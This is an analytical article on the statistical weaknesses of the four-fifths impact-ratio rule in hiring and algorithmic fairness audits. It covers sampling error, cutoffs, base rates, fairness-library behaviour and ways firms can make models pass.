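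The audit-AI instructions, as Watkins and colleagues quote them, wrongly described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Fairlearn's developers, by contrast, headed a section of their guide "The Four Fifths Rule: Often Misapplied". They warn that the threshold can give users a false sense of legal safety, and that comparing many small groups makes it more likely that at least one will fail.

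Fairlearn's own demonstration shows how much one person's outcome can change the ratio when a group is small. The function returns a ratio of 0.67 for 18 people in three groups, one of which has only four members. Three of those four have a favourable outcome, compared with half of each of the other two groups. If one of the three had been rejected, the ratio would have been 1.00, but the function gives no warning that its result is this sensitive.

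Users can ask Fairlearn for confidence intervals, which it estimates by bootstrapping. It draws many new random samples from the original data and recalculates the figures for each one. In an example from its *Confidence Interval Estimation* page, a group of seven has a selection rate of 71 percent, and about two-thirds of the recalculated rates fall between 50 and 89 percent.

SolasAI, another fairness library, flags a gap only if it is statistically significant as well as large, which resembles California's approach in 1972. Users can also set a minimum difference between the rates. If the minimum is 2 percentage points, the library does not flag a model that makes offers to 1 percent of Black applicants and 2.5 percent of white applicants, although the impact ratio is 0.40. A sensible minimum depends on how many people apply and what they lose if they are rejected.

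### The case for the metric

The impact ratio is more practical than measures of error because it depends only on decisions. To compare error rates, an auditor would need to know which applicants were qualified, but an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job.

Even when an employer has records of past outcomes, those records may reflect unfair decisions. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a firm that once discriminated and now trains a model on its old hiring decisions. A model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would have no errors for any group, so comparing error rates would show no disparity, but the impact ratio would still show the gap in selection rates.

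Raghavan and Kim add that monitoring selection rates can lead firms to better models. Developers can often build several models with similar accuracy but different gaps between groups. Without some pressure to look at the gaps, a firm has little reason to search for the model with the smallest gap.

These arguments support comparing selection rates, but they apply equally to a significance test or a simple difference between the rates. The argument for 0.80 in particular is that a shared benchmark has some value even if the number is arbitrary. Anyone can understand it, buyers can use it to compare vendors, and vendors can't choose a more convenient threshold after seeing their results. But the benchmark is less uniform than it looks, because one package divides by the highest selection rate and another by the majority group's, so the same decisions can pass in one and fail in the other.

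### Judging past decisions and training a model to pass

Raghavan and Kim (2024, *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, vol. 8) distinguish between using the ratio to judge past decisions and using it to shape a new model. When a court examines real hiring decisions about real applicants and finds a low ratio, it asks why the gap arose. A developer who is still building a model can make the ratio a target.

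Developers ordinarily train a classifier to predict as accurately as possible. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, they can add the constraint that its impact ratio be at least 0.8. Hiring-software firms often do something similar by hand. They build a model, test its selection rates, remove the attributes that contribute to any significant gap, and rebuild it until it passes.

Commercial software can automate the search. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a tool that builds and compares models for the user, who can choose to optimise a combined score for accuracy and impact ratio. The score equals the model's accuracy if the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.11, and is lower outside that range. The search therefore favours models within the range, regardless of why their selection rates are similar.

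In AIF360's medical tutorial, raising the impact ratio made the predictions less accurate. An ordinary model had an impact ratio of about 0.43 between non-white and white patients, and a balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error rate) of 78 percent. Giving the training examples different weights raised the ratio to 0.75 and lowered balanced accuracy to 75 percent. A method that penalises predictions for depending on race raised the ratio to 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold, but balanced accuracy fell to 69 percent. Patients would depend on these predictions for extra care, so the higher ratio alone does not show which model is better for them.

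Even a model that selects people at random can pass the four-fifths rule because, as Raghavan and Kim point out, it will tend to select each group at the same rate. Fairlearn's developers describe a more troubling case, taken from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company selects from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The impact ratio is 1.00, but the carelessly chosen group will later perform worse and acquire a bad record.

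Firms can also improve the ratio without changing how the model treats real applicants, because they choose the test data. Suppose a model selects 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.67. If the firm adds to the test data six well-qualified women whom the model selects, the women's rate becomes 26 of 106 and the ratio rises to 0.82.

An honest firm faces a milder version of this problem because it has to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim note that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. For software that searches a platform for the ten best candidates, it isn't clear who counts as an applicant. It could be everyone on the platform, or only people in the same industry. A firm can also choose a cutoff at which the selection rates are similar, even if the scores strongly favour one group.

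A developer can still reasonably aim for similar selection rates. Industrial psychologists have long considered the impact ratio when designing hiring tests, but they weigh it against evidence that the test predicts job performance. An automatic search with a fixed target for the ratio leaves out that judgement unless the developer builds it in.

Raghavan and Kim would keep selection-rate tests in audits but add others. Developers have outcomes for the people in their training data, so before releasing a model they can check how accurate it is overall and within each group, and whether the same score means the same thing for different groups. Any unfairness in the recorded outcomes carries over into these checks, so comparing selection rates remains useful. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later discrimination claims, because that would give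 the firm a reason to choose data on which its model passes.

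## How often chance alone produces or hides a flag

Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply to an employer, and each applicant has a 30 percent chance of being hired, regardless of sex. The four-fifths rule will flag a disparity against one sex or the other in about three out of four hiring rounds, and all of these flags will be due to chance.

### Two groups of ten

When the groups are the same size, the women's impact ratio is the number of women hired divided by the number of men hired. The binomial distribution gives the probability of hiring exactly k people out of n when each has the same independent chance p:

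P(k) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

If 10 applicants each have a 30 percent chance of being hired, the most likely result is three hires, but that happens only 27 percent of the time. The table lists every result that puts the women's ratio below 0.80.

| Men hired | Women hired, if the ratio is below 0.80 | Chance of this many men | Chance of so few women | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
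| 1 | 0 | 12.1% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 26.7% | 38.3% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 20.0% | 65.0% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 0 to 3 | 10.3% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0 to 4 | 3.7% | 85.0% | 3.1% |
| 7 or more | up to 5, 6 or 7 | 1.1% | over 95% | 1.0% |

The last column comes to about 38 percent. Men face the same risk, so the chance of a flag against one sex or the other is 76 percent. In another 19 percent of rounds the employer hires equal numbers of men and women, and in the remaining 5 percent the numbers differ but the ratio passes. Unequal numbers rarely pass because one group must have at least five hires. With fewer, the closest unequal ratio is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

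The EEOC's one-person check, which sets a flag aside if moving one job would reverse the gap, removes some of these. In groups of equal size, it applies only when the numbers hired differ by one. With groups of ten, it removes about two-fifths of the false flags, lowering the chance of one against women from 38 to 23 percent, and against either sex from 76 to 46 percent. Vining, McPhillips and Boardman, in *Use of Statistical Evidence in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (1986), wrote that the check makes little difference in practice, which is true of larger groups because a gap of one hire is too small to cause a flag.

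Now suppose the underlying rates do differ, at 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women. The ratio is 0.67, so the rule should flag the disparity. With 10 applicants of each sex, the same calculation gives a 59 percent chance of a flag against women and a 41 percent chance of a missed flag. In about one round in five, the rule flags men instead.

A flag against women is only about 1.6 times as likely when women face this disparity (59 percent) as when they face none (38 percent), so someone who thought discrimination unlikely before seeing a flag should still think it unlikely afterwards.

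### An approximation for larger groups

Listing outcomes becomes tedious as groups grow, but a normal approximation, based on the bell curve, gives the answer in a few steps:

1. In a group of n people with an underlying selection rate p, the observed rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n).
2. Dividing by p expresses this as a fraction of the rate, √((1 − p)/(np)). When the errors are small, this is also the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the observed rate.
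3. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add up.

The standard error of the log ratio, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, is therefore

SE = √( (1 − p1)/(n1 × p1) + (1 − p2)/(n2 × p2) )

The rule flags a group when the log of its ratio is below ln 0.80, which is −0.223. You can estimate how often this happens by dividing the difference between −0.223 and the log of the underlying ratio by the standard error, then looking up the result in a table of the normal distribution. De Corte and Lievens (2005), in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*, recommend this approximation only when the expected number of selections from the smaller group is at least five.

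If two groups of 100 people each have an underlying rate of 30 percent, each term under the square root is 0.7 ÷ 30, or 0.0233, and the standard error is 0.216. Equal rates have a log ratio of zero, which is 0.223 ÷ 0.216 = 1.03 standard errors above the threshold of −0.223. About 15 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.03 standard errors below its mean, so the rule flags a given group, such as women, about 15 percent of the time by chance, and one group or the other about 30 percent of the time.

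The difference between those two figures matters when comparing error rates. A plaintiff's lawyer may check only whether women have the lower rate, but under the 1978 text either sex can have the higher rate, so an auditor who checks both directions has twice the chance of a false flag.

The next table gives the chance of a false flag against a named group for several group sizes, and the group size needed to keep that chance to 5 percent. Both groups are the same size and have the same underlying rate.

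| Underlying selection rate | 100 per group | 300 per group | 1,000 per group | Size needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 5% | about 980 per group |
| 30% | 15% | 4% | under 0.1% | about 250 per group |
| 50% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | about 110 per group |

The sizes in the last column are worked out backward from a 5 percent risk that chance flags a given group. Five percent of the normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard errors below the mean, so the standard error must be 0.223 ÷ 1.645, or 0.136. Solving the formula for n gives 108.7 × (1 − p)/p people per group. Holding the combined risk for both groups to 5 percent takes about 42 percent more people.

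A selective employer needs far more applicants than a lenient one to get an equally reliable ratio. The required number of hires varies much less, from about 54 per group at a selection rate of 50 percent to 98 at a rate of 10 percent. If a company hires 20 of 2,000 applicants, nearly all of the sampling error in its ratio comes from the small number of hires.

### Missed flags and ratios near the threshold

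The same formula gives the chance of a missed flag. Suppose 30 men and 30 women apply, and the underlying rates are 50 percent for men and 35 percent for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70. The terms under the square root are 0.5 ÷ 15 and 0.65 ÷ 10.5, which add up to 0.095, so the standard error is 0.309. The log of 0.70 is −0.357, which is 0.43 standard errors below the log of 0.80. About a third of such samples have a ratio of 0.80 or more and are not flagged. Reducing missed flags to 5 percent would take about 430 people per group.

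A flag is better evidence of a real disparity when the groups are larger. With 100 people per group, the rule flags women about 77 percent of the time if the underlying rates are 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women, and 15 percent of the time if both rates are 30 percent. A flag is therefore about five times as likely under the real disparity as under equal rates.

When the underlying ratio is exactly 0.80, the rule flags about half of all samples, even though a ratio of 0.80 is supposed to pass. Collecting more data does not help, because it narrows the spread of observed ratios but still leaves about half of them below the threshold. For example, if the underlying rates are 50 and 40 percent, 95 percent of observed ratios lie between about 0.59 and 1.09 with 100 people per group, and between 0.78 and 0.83 with 10,000 per group.

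Ratios slightly below 0.80 have nearly the same problem. If the underlying rates are 50 and 39 percent, a ratio of 0.78, it takes about 10,800 people per group to reduce the chance of a missed flag to 5 percent. Few employers have that many applicants for one job. When the observed ratio is 0.78 or 0.82, a reader can therefore infer almost nothing from a pass or fail about whether the procedure's underlying ratio is above or below 0.80.

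### Why the smaller group matters most

The formula adds its two terms, so a large group cannot offset the error from a small one. Suppose 1,000 men and 50 women apply, with an underlying rate of 30 percent for both. The men contribute 0.7 ÷ 300, or 0.002, and the women contribute 0.7 ÷ 15, or 0.047. The standard error is 0.221, almost the same as for two groups of 100, and the chance of a false flag against women is 16 percent. A million more men would lower that chance only to 15 percent, whereas 50 more women would lower it to 8 percent.

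The exemption for groups below 2 percent of applicants depends on a group's share of the pool rather than its size. In a pool of 1,000, a group of 20 is just large enough to be included. If the reference group's rate is 30 percent, the rule flags the group of 20 whenever four or fewer of its members succeed, which happens 24 percent of the time even if its underlying rate is also 30 percent.

The extreme case is a group with one member. The City of Urbana, Illinois (2014) recorded adverse impact figures for the selection of an arborist in which 5 of 17 men and 0 of 1 women succeeded, so the ratio for women was zero. If the woman had succeeded in place of one of the men, the women's rate would have been 100 percent and the men's 24 percent, producing a flag against men instead. Any choice of five people from those 18 would therefore have produced a flag. The flag against the woman would be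 dismissed under the one-person check.

Small groups often have no selections even when nothing is wrong. If the underlying rate is 10 percent, a group of 20 has a 12 percent chance of no selections. Its ratio is then zero as long as the employer selects anyone from another group, so apparent total exclusion can easily be due to chance. At that rate, a group needs at least 29 people for the chance of no selections to fall below 5 percent.

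The approximation also fails when a group has no selections, because zero has no logarithm and the standard error formula would require dividing by zero. If that group is a reference group fixed in advance, the impact ratio itself is undefined. Under the 1978 text, the ratio is undefined only when the employer selects nobody.

### A fixed number of hires

The calculations so far let the total number of hires vary by chance, which suits a test with a pass mark that any number of people may reach. But an employer with six vacancies will usually make six hires, so each job that goes to a man is one fewer for women.

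Two papers in the same 1979 issue of *Management Science* started from different assumptions. Greenberg, in *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, assumed that every member of a group had the same probability of passing and calculated the errors for samples from two and three groups. Boardman, in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, assumed that the employer had decided in advance how many people to select.

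Fixing the number of hires noticeably changes the chance of a flag when groups are small. If an employer picks six people at random from 10 men and 10 women, only a split of three and three passes, so the chance of a flag is 63 percent. If the employer picks five, a flag is certain, because the most even split is three and two, a ratio of 0.67. The same is true of any odd number of hires below nine when the groups are equal in size. Nine hires can pass with a split of five and four, a ratio of 0.8.

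For larger groups, the choice of model hardly matters. Both models have the same standard error formula once the numbers hired are large, so the sample sizes above hold whether an employer has a fixed number of vacancies or a pass mark.

De Corte and Lievens work out the fixed-number case for a medical course with 300 applicants, 240 from a majority group and 60 from a minority group. The course admits the 30 with the highest test scores. When scores have the same distribution in both groups, the number of minority students admitted follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing names from a hat without putting them back. The table also covers the case where the minority group's average score is 0.2 standard deviations lower, a fairly small gap.

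| Minority students admitted | Impact ratio | Chance of this many or fewer, equal scores | Chance of this many or fewer, small score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 4% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 11% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 24% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 42% | 73% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 61% | 86% |

Six minority students would be a proportionate share. Five gives a ratio of exactly 0.80, which passes, so a false flag requires four or fewer, and the probability of that is 24 percent. If a ratio of exactly 0.80 failed, the probability would be 42 percent. The normal approximation gives 30 percent because it treats the ratio as continuous, although the ratio can't take any value between 0.62 and 0.80.

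With the small score gap, the ratio would be about 0.70 in a very large pool of applicants, yet 47 percent of intakes would not be flagged. A college could therefore use the same test for two years and fail the four-fifths rule in the first but pass in the second, even if only the applicants changed.

### What counts as a missed flag

Greenberg concluded that the rule often leads to large errors, with many cases of discrimination going undetected and many fair procedures failing. Vining and colleagues wrote that false findings of discrimination are likely when samples are small, and that employers who discriminate are likely to pass when samples are large.

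The second half of that claim seems to contradict the formula, under which missed flags become rarer as samples grow, because Vining and colleagues count any real difference in selection rates as discrimination the rule should detect, even when the underlying ratio is above 0.80. Suppose the underlying rates are 50 and 45 percent, a ratio of 0.90. With 1,000 people per group, the rule flags the lower rate less than 1 percent of the time. Vining and colleagues consider that an error, but it is mostly what the agencies that wrote the rule intended, since they wanted to concentrate on larger gaps. The disagreement is about how large a gap should matter, so larger samples cannot settle it.

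Vining and colleagues add that the four-fifths rule and a significance test agree when an employer selects about 200 people. The rule flags more employers below that number, and the significance test flags more above it. The figure is a reasonable average, since for two groups of equal size and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the approximation puts the crossover at about 150 selections when the selection rate is 50 percent and about 280 when it is 10 percent. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) reports that both methods remain in wide use. An employer far from the crossover can therefore easily fail one and pass the other.

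### More than two groups

The risk of a false flag grows quickly with the number of groups, because each added group may have an unusually low rate, or an unusually high one that puts other groups below the 80 percent threshold. The table shows the approximate chance that at least one group falls below 80 percent of the highest rate when every group has 100 people and the same underlying rate of 30 percent.

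| Number of groups | Chance of at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 99% |

If five groups all have an underlying rate of 30 percent, the highest observed rate will be about 35 percent on average and the lowest about 25 percent. The ratio of those averages is 0.70. Chance has probably raised the highest observed rate above that group's underlying rate, and the rule compares every other group with that rate.

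Choosing the reference group before seeing the results, and comparing the other four groups only with it, lowers the chance of at least one false flag from 84 to about 36 percent. However, this fixed comparison misses a low rate for the reference group itself and any gaps among the other four. The software packages that divide by the majority's rate therefore produce fewer false flags than the rule in the 1978 text would, partly because they make fewer comparisons.

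Greenberg calculated, for up to ten groups, how many applicants each group needs before the lowest observed rate can be expected to reach four-fifths of the highest when the underlying rates are equal. With an underlying rate of 30 percent, a normal approximation to this standard gives about 60 people per group for two groups, 260 for five and 450 for ten. At these sizes the expected lowest and highest rates only just meet the threshold, so two groups of 60 still have a 42 percent chance of a false flag.

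### How sample size distorts the metric itself

A larger sample does not always lower the risk of a false flag. Suppose two groups have the same true selection rate of 30 percent, and the reference group is so large that its observed rate is also about 30 percent. The small group then passes if its observed rate is at least 24 percent. A group of four passes if one member is selected (25 percent), so its chance of a false flag is the chance that nobody is selected, which is 24 percent. A group of five needs two selections, because one in five is only 20 percent, and its chance of a false flag is 53 percent. The risk falls to 26 percent for a group of eight, then rises to 46 percent for a group of nine.

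Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call this unevenness "jaggedness" and trace it through 21 metrics for classifiers. They start with the confusion matrix, a table that counts a classifier's decisions in four cells: qualified people accepted, qualified people rejected, unqualified people accepted and unqualified people rejected. A group of 10 can produce only 286 different tables, while a group of 100 can produce 176,851. Two groups of different sizes can therefore have different distributions of metric scores even if the classifier treats them identically. Briscoe and colleagues include disparate impact, as Feldman and colleagues define it, among the affected fairness metrics.

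Small samples also shift the average impact ratio. De Corte and Lievens show this with 20 applicants, two of them from a minority, and three hires made without regard to group. In 72 percent of rounds, neither minority applicant is hired and the ratio is zero. In 27 percent, one is hired and the ratio is 4.5. In the rest, both are hired and the ratio is 18. The average ratio is 1.49, although the underlying ratio is 1.00 and most rounds end in a flag against the minority. With 500 applicants in the same proportions, the average is 1.01.

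An auditor who averages the selection-rate ratios of many small employers could wrongly conclude that the employers favour minority applicants. Adding up each group's applicants and hires across all employers before calculating the ratio avoids this, as long as the employers have similar selection rates and similar mixes of applicants.

Briscoe and colleagues also count the tables for which each metric is undefined. The selection rate is defined for any group with members, but the true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts, is undefined if nobody in the group is qualified. This happens in 11 of the 286 possible tables for a group of 10. That count can understate the problem because the tables are not equally likely. If the base rate is 10 percent, a group of 10 has a 35 percent chance of containing no qualified people. Undefined values will occur more often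 in toolkits that apply the 0.8 threshold to error rates than in those that apply it only to selection rates.

Briscoe and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, the MATCH test, estimates how often a group of a given size would score as low as it did if it followed the reference group's pattern. If the reference rate is 30 percent and 2 of 10 people in the small group succeed, the binomial distribution gives a 38 percent chance of two or fewer successes, so the ratio of 0.67 is weak evidence of a real difference. The test treats the reference rate as exactly known, which is reasonable for a reference group of thousands but not for one of 10. They leave uncertainty in the reference rate to future work.

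The second remedy, cross-prior smoothing, adds a few imaginary people to the small group, divided among the four cells in the same proportions as the reference group. Briscoe and colleagues tested it on American income data and on records from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They repeatedly drew small samples of 5 to 150 people from larger groups and compared each sample's scores with those of the whole group. Smoothing reduced the average squared error for all 15 metrics they tested. They recommend adding the equivalent of 5 to 20 people and using a reference group of at least 100.

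Smoothing is better suited to estimating a group's rate than to testing whether groups differ. Suppose an auditor adds 10 imaginary people to the group in which 2 of 10 people succeed, and 3 of the 10 succeed, to match the reference rate of 30 percent. The smoothed rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 percent, and the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The flag disappears because the added people make the group resemble the reference group, and that resemblance is what the auditor wanted to check. In a group of 100 with 20 successes, the same 10 imaginary people raise the ratio only to 0.70, and the flag remains.

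## How cutoffs and base rates change the ratio

The impact ratio depends on the cutoff, which the employer chooses, and on the groups' base rates, over which the employer usually has little control. Unlike sampling error, these effects do not shrink as the number of applicants grows. Either can move a ratio across the 0.80 line, even when an auditor knows every selection rate exactly.

### The same test at different cutoffs

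Psychologists often model two groups' test scores as bell curves of equal width with different averages. De Corte and Lievens use this model and measure the gap between the averages in standard deviations. If a test has a standard deviation of 10 points and the groups average 55 and 50, the gap is half a standard deviation.

The impact ratio at any cutoff takes three steps:

1. Choose the share of the higher-scoring group that passes. If half pass, the cutoff is that group's average, 55.
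2. Measure how far this cutoff lies from the other group's average. Here it is 5 points above, or half a standard deviation.
3. Look up the share of a normal distribution beyond that point, which is 31 percent. The ratio is 31 ÷ 50, or 0.62.

The table shows the same calculation for a lenient and a strict cutoff. The last column is the lower-scoring group's rejection rate divided by the higher-scoring group's.

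| Higher-scoring group passing | Lower-scoring group passing | Impact ratio | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.87 | 2.17 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 1.07 |

The test and the test takers are the same in every row, but the first cutoff passes the rule and the other two fail it. With a gap of this size, the ratio reaches 0.80 only if at least about 81 percent of the higher-scoring group pass. For a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the required pass rate is about 36 percent. For a gap of one standard deviation, which De Corte and Lievens cite as typical between white and Black test takers on cognitive ability tests, it is about 96 percent.

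Employers usually decide how many people to select overall, not what share of one group should pass. De Corte and Lievens therefore find the cutoff c that gives the intended overall selection rate S:

m × [1 − Φ(c)] + (1 − m) × [1 − Φ(c − d)] = S

Here m is the minority's share of applicants, d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The impact ratio is [1 − Φ(c)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c − d)]. The next table gives this ratio for an unlimited pool in which the lower-scoring minority makes up 10 percent of applicants.

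| Share of all applicants selected | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

De Corte and Lievens print lower figures for the first row (0.815, 0.574 and 0.279), but those match a selection rate of 40 percent, so the first row above is recalculated from their formula. With the smallest gap, an employer using the same test passes the four-fifths rule when selecting half of all applicants but fails when selecting a quarter.

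Raghavan and Kim compare two hiring processes. One hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The other hires 90 percent and 73 percent, a ratio of 0.81. The rule flags the first process, where the rates differ by half a percentage point, but not the second, where they differ by 17 points. In the bell-curve model, the first pair of rates implies a score gap of about 0.12 standard deviations, and the second a gap of about 0.67.

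Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first process is the greater threat to equal opportunity, since it affects far fewer Black applicants. Per 1,000 Black applicants, the first process hires 5 fewer people than it would at the white hiring rate, and the second hires 170 fewer. The difference in rates is therefore the better guide to how many applicants lose out. But the ratio is the better guide to the makeup of the workforce. If equal numbers of each group apply, the first process produces three Black hires for every four white ones, and the second produces slightly more than three.

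Employers may also use the same scores twice. Suppose a screening program recommends everyone above the lenient cutoff in the first table, and a recruiter then hires from the top of the ranking until the jobs are filled, which happens at the strict cutoff. An audit of the recommendations would find a ratio of 0.87, but the ratio for hires would be 0.37. Raghavan and Kim warn that passing the four-fifths rule at an early stage can obscure the later effect of unequal scores.

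### Counting rejections instead of selections

The 1978 rule has no threshold for rejection rates, but a mirrored version would flag a group whose members are rejected more than 1.25 times as often as the reference group's. In the table of three cutoffs, the two rules give the same result only at the middle one. The mirrored rule flags the lenient cutoff, where the rejection ratio is 2.17, and passes the strict one, where it is 1.07, while the original rule does the opposite.

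The same problem arises in tests of AI models. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed face photographs to eight models that accept images and text, and asked questions such as whether to invite the person to an interview. The average gap in the rate of adverse answers between the most and least affected demographic groups ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points across the models. Where adverse answers were rare, even a small gap meant that one group received them several times as often as another. The four-fifths rule could miss this. If a model gave adverse answers about 0.2 percent of one group and 0.8 percent of another, the second group would receive them four times as often, but the ratio of the two groups' non-adverse rates would be 0.99.

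James Scanlan, a lawyer who has written about this pattern for decades, gives an example in the Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?* In it, 80 percent of white applicants and 63 percent of minority applicants pass a test, for a ratio of 0.79. If the employer lowers the cutoff so that 95 and 87 percent pass, the ratio rises to 0.92, which meets the four-fifths rule. But minority applicants now fail 2.6 times as often as white applicants, up from 1.85 times.

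Scanlan argues that mortgage lenders have faced conflicting demands from federal agencies. Since at least 1994, the agencies have urged lenders to relax their lending criteria, while judging their fairness by how much more often they reject minority applicants than other applicants. A lender that relaxed its criteria would tend to raise that ratio and so look less fair.

*Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (2017) proves that lowering the cutoff always raises both the impact ratio and the rejection ratio if the proportion of the lower-scoring group with a given score, divided by the proportion of the higher-scoring group with that score, falls steadily as scores rise. The impact ratio is an average of this quotient over the scores above the cutoff, and the rejection ratio is an average over the scores below it. Lowering the cutoff adds larger quotients to the first average and removes the smallest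 ones from the second, so both rise.

When two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width but different averages, lowering the cutoff raises both the impact ratio and the rejection ratio. National figures for the SAT reading test come close to this pattern, with averages of 531 for white students and 429 for Black students and standard deviations of 100 and 103. Lowering the cutoff from 600 to 400 raises the impact ratio from 0.20 to 0.68 and the rejection ratio from about 1.3 to 4.1. A particular college could see different ratios, because students tend to apply where they expect to get in.

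The pattern can fail when one group's scores are more spread out. *Risk ratios and Scanlan’s HRX* gives an example in which one group averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.1. At a cutoff of 0.5, the lower-average group has an impact ratio of 0.93. At 1.5, both groups pass at the same rate. At 3, about 0.9 percent of the lower-average group pass compared with 0.6 percent of the other, so the four-fifths rule flags a disparity against the higher-average group. An employer who hires only top scorers therefore can't predict the ratio from the averages alone.

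Scanlan goes too far in concluding that, where passing a test settles the outcome, the cutoff has no bearing on the size of the test's disparate impact. In Scanlan's own example, lowering the cutoff reduces minority failures from 37 to 13 per 100 and narrows the gap in pass rates from 17 percentage points to 8. The minority applicants who now pass are better off, whatever happens to the rejection ratio. The example better supports the conclusion that no single ratio can show whether a change helped.

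A developer can also bring a ratio close to 1 by treating everyone worse. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests a tool that adjusts a trained model's decisions to satisfy a fairness constraint. On two sets of loans, the ratio between groups' predicted default rates ended at 0.973 and 0.992. But one model went from predicting default for under 4 percent of borrowers to about 40 percent in every income group, when only 20 percent of borrowers in the data defaulted. An auditor who saw only the ratios would have taken this for an improvement.

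### Groups with different base rates

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A 50 are qualified and in group B 35 are, so the base rates are 0.50 and 0.35. A classifier selects some qualified people (its true positive rate) and, by mistake, some unqualified ones (its false positive rate). Together with the base rate, these two rates determine the selection rate:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

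The table applies this formula to three classifiers, each of which has the same error rates in both groups.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | Flag |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | Flag |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 41 | 0.82 | Pass |

The first classifier never makes a mistake, and the rule flags it. The third is wrong about one person in five, and it passes. Rearranging the formula shows why:

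selection rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × base rate

The first term is the same for both groups, and only the second depends on the base rate. As a classifier makes more of both kinds of error, the first term grows and the second shrinks, which moves the ratio towards 1. If a classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, its selections carry no information about who is qualified, and the ratio is exactly 1.00.

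Missing qualified people does not have this effect by itself. A classifier that selects 60 percent of qualified people and no unqualified ones selects 30 people from A and 21 from B, so the ratio is again 0.70. The ratio depends on the false positive rate relative to the true positive rate. With these base rates, it reaches 0.80 once the false positive rate is a fifth of the true positive rate. A classifier with equal false positive and false negative rates must therefore be wrong about at least one applicant in six to pass. This also helps explain the effect of cutoffs, since a stricter cutoff usually removes a larger share of unqualified people than of qualified ones, which pushes the ratio back towards the ratio of the base rates.

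When few people are qualified, false positives can hide a base-rate gap almost completely. Suppose the base rates are 10 and 7 percent, which also have a ratio of 0.70. The middle classifier in the table then selects 18 percent of group A and 15.6 percent of group B, for a ratio of 0.87. It passes the four-fifths rule because many of its selections are false positives, including half of those from group A.

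A classifier can also pass while treating qualified people in one group much worse. Imagine one that selects these people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 45 of 50 | 25 of 35 |
| Unqualified people selected | 5 of 50 | 16 of 65 |
| Total selected | 50 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

The ratio is 0.82, the same as for the third classifier above, but this one rejects 29 percent of the qualified people in group B and only 10 percent of those in group A. The extra unqualified people accepted from group B offset the qualified people rejected, because the ratio includes everyone accepted, qualified or not.

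Measures of error would reveal this. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that when base rates differ, requiring equal selection rates can make a model much less useful, while requiring equal error rates still allows a perfect predictor. However, a theorem Chouldechova proved in 2017 implies that if base rates differ and an imperfect classifier has equal true and false positive rates across groups, the people it selects from each group cannot be equally likely to be qualified. The third classifier in the earlier table has equal error rates, but 80 percent of the people it selects from group A are qualified, compared with 68 percent of those from group B.

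### When the test data have different base rates

By the same formula, a model can pass before release and fail afterwards. Suppose a developer builds a test set in which half of each group is qualified, perhaps to measure error rates equally well for both. The classifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 selects 50 percent of each group, so its ratio is 1.00. An employer then uses it on applicants with base rates of 0.50 and 0.35. Its error rates stay the same, but its ratio falls to 0.76, below the 0.80 threshold.

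The same classifier can also fail the four-fifths rule in testing and pass it in use. If a developer tests it on old records with base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, the ratio is 0.68. For an employer whose applicants from both groups are equally well qualified, the ratio would be 1.00.

Raghavan and Kim point out that a test set can match the demographic make-up of the applicants and still include too many well-qualified members of one group. Developers can reweight the data to match known characteristics of the applicants, such as education, but not characteristics they haven't measured. Some test sets aren't designed to represent applicants. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses 24 invented profiles, and its analysis includes the warning that profiles chosen for a purpose "are not a population".

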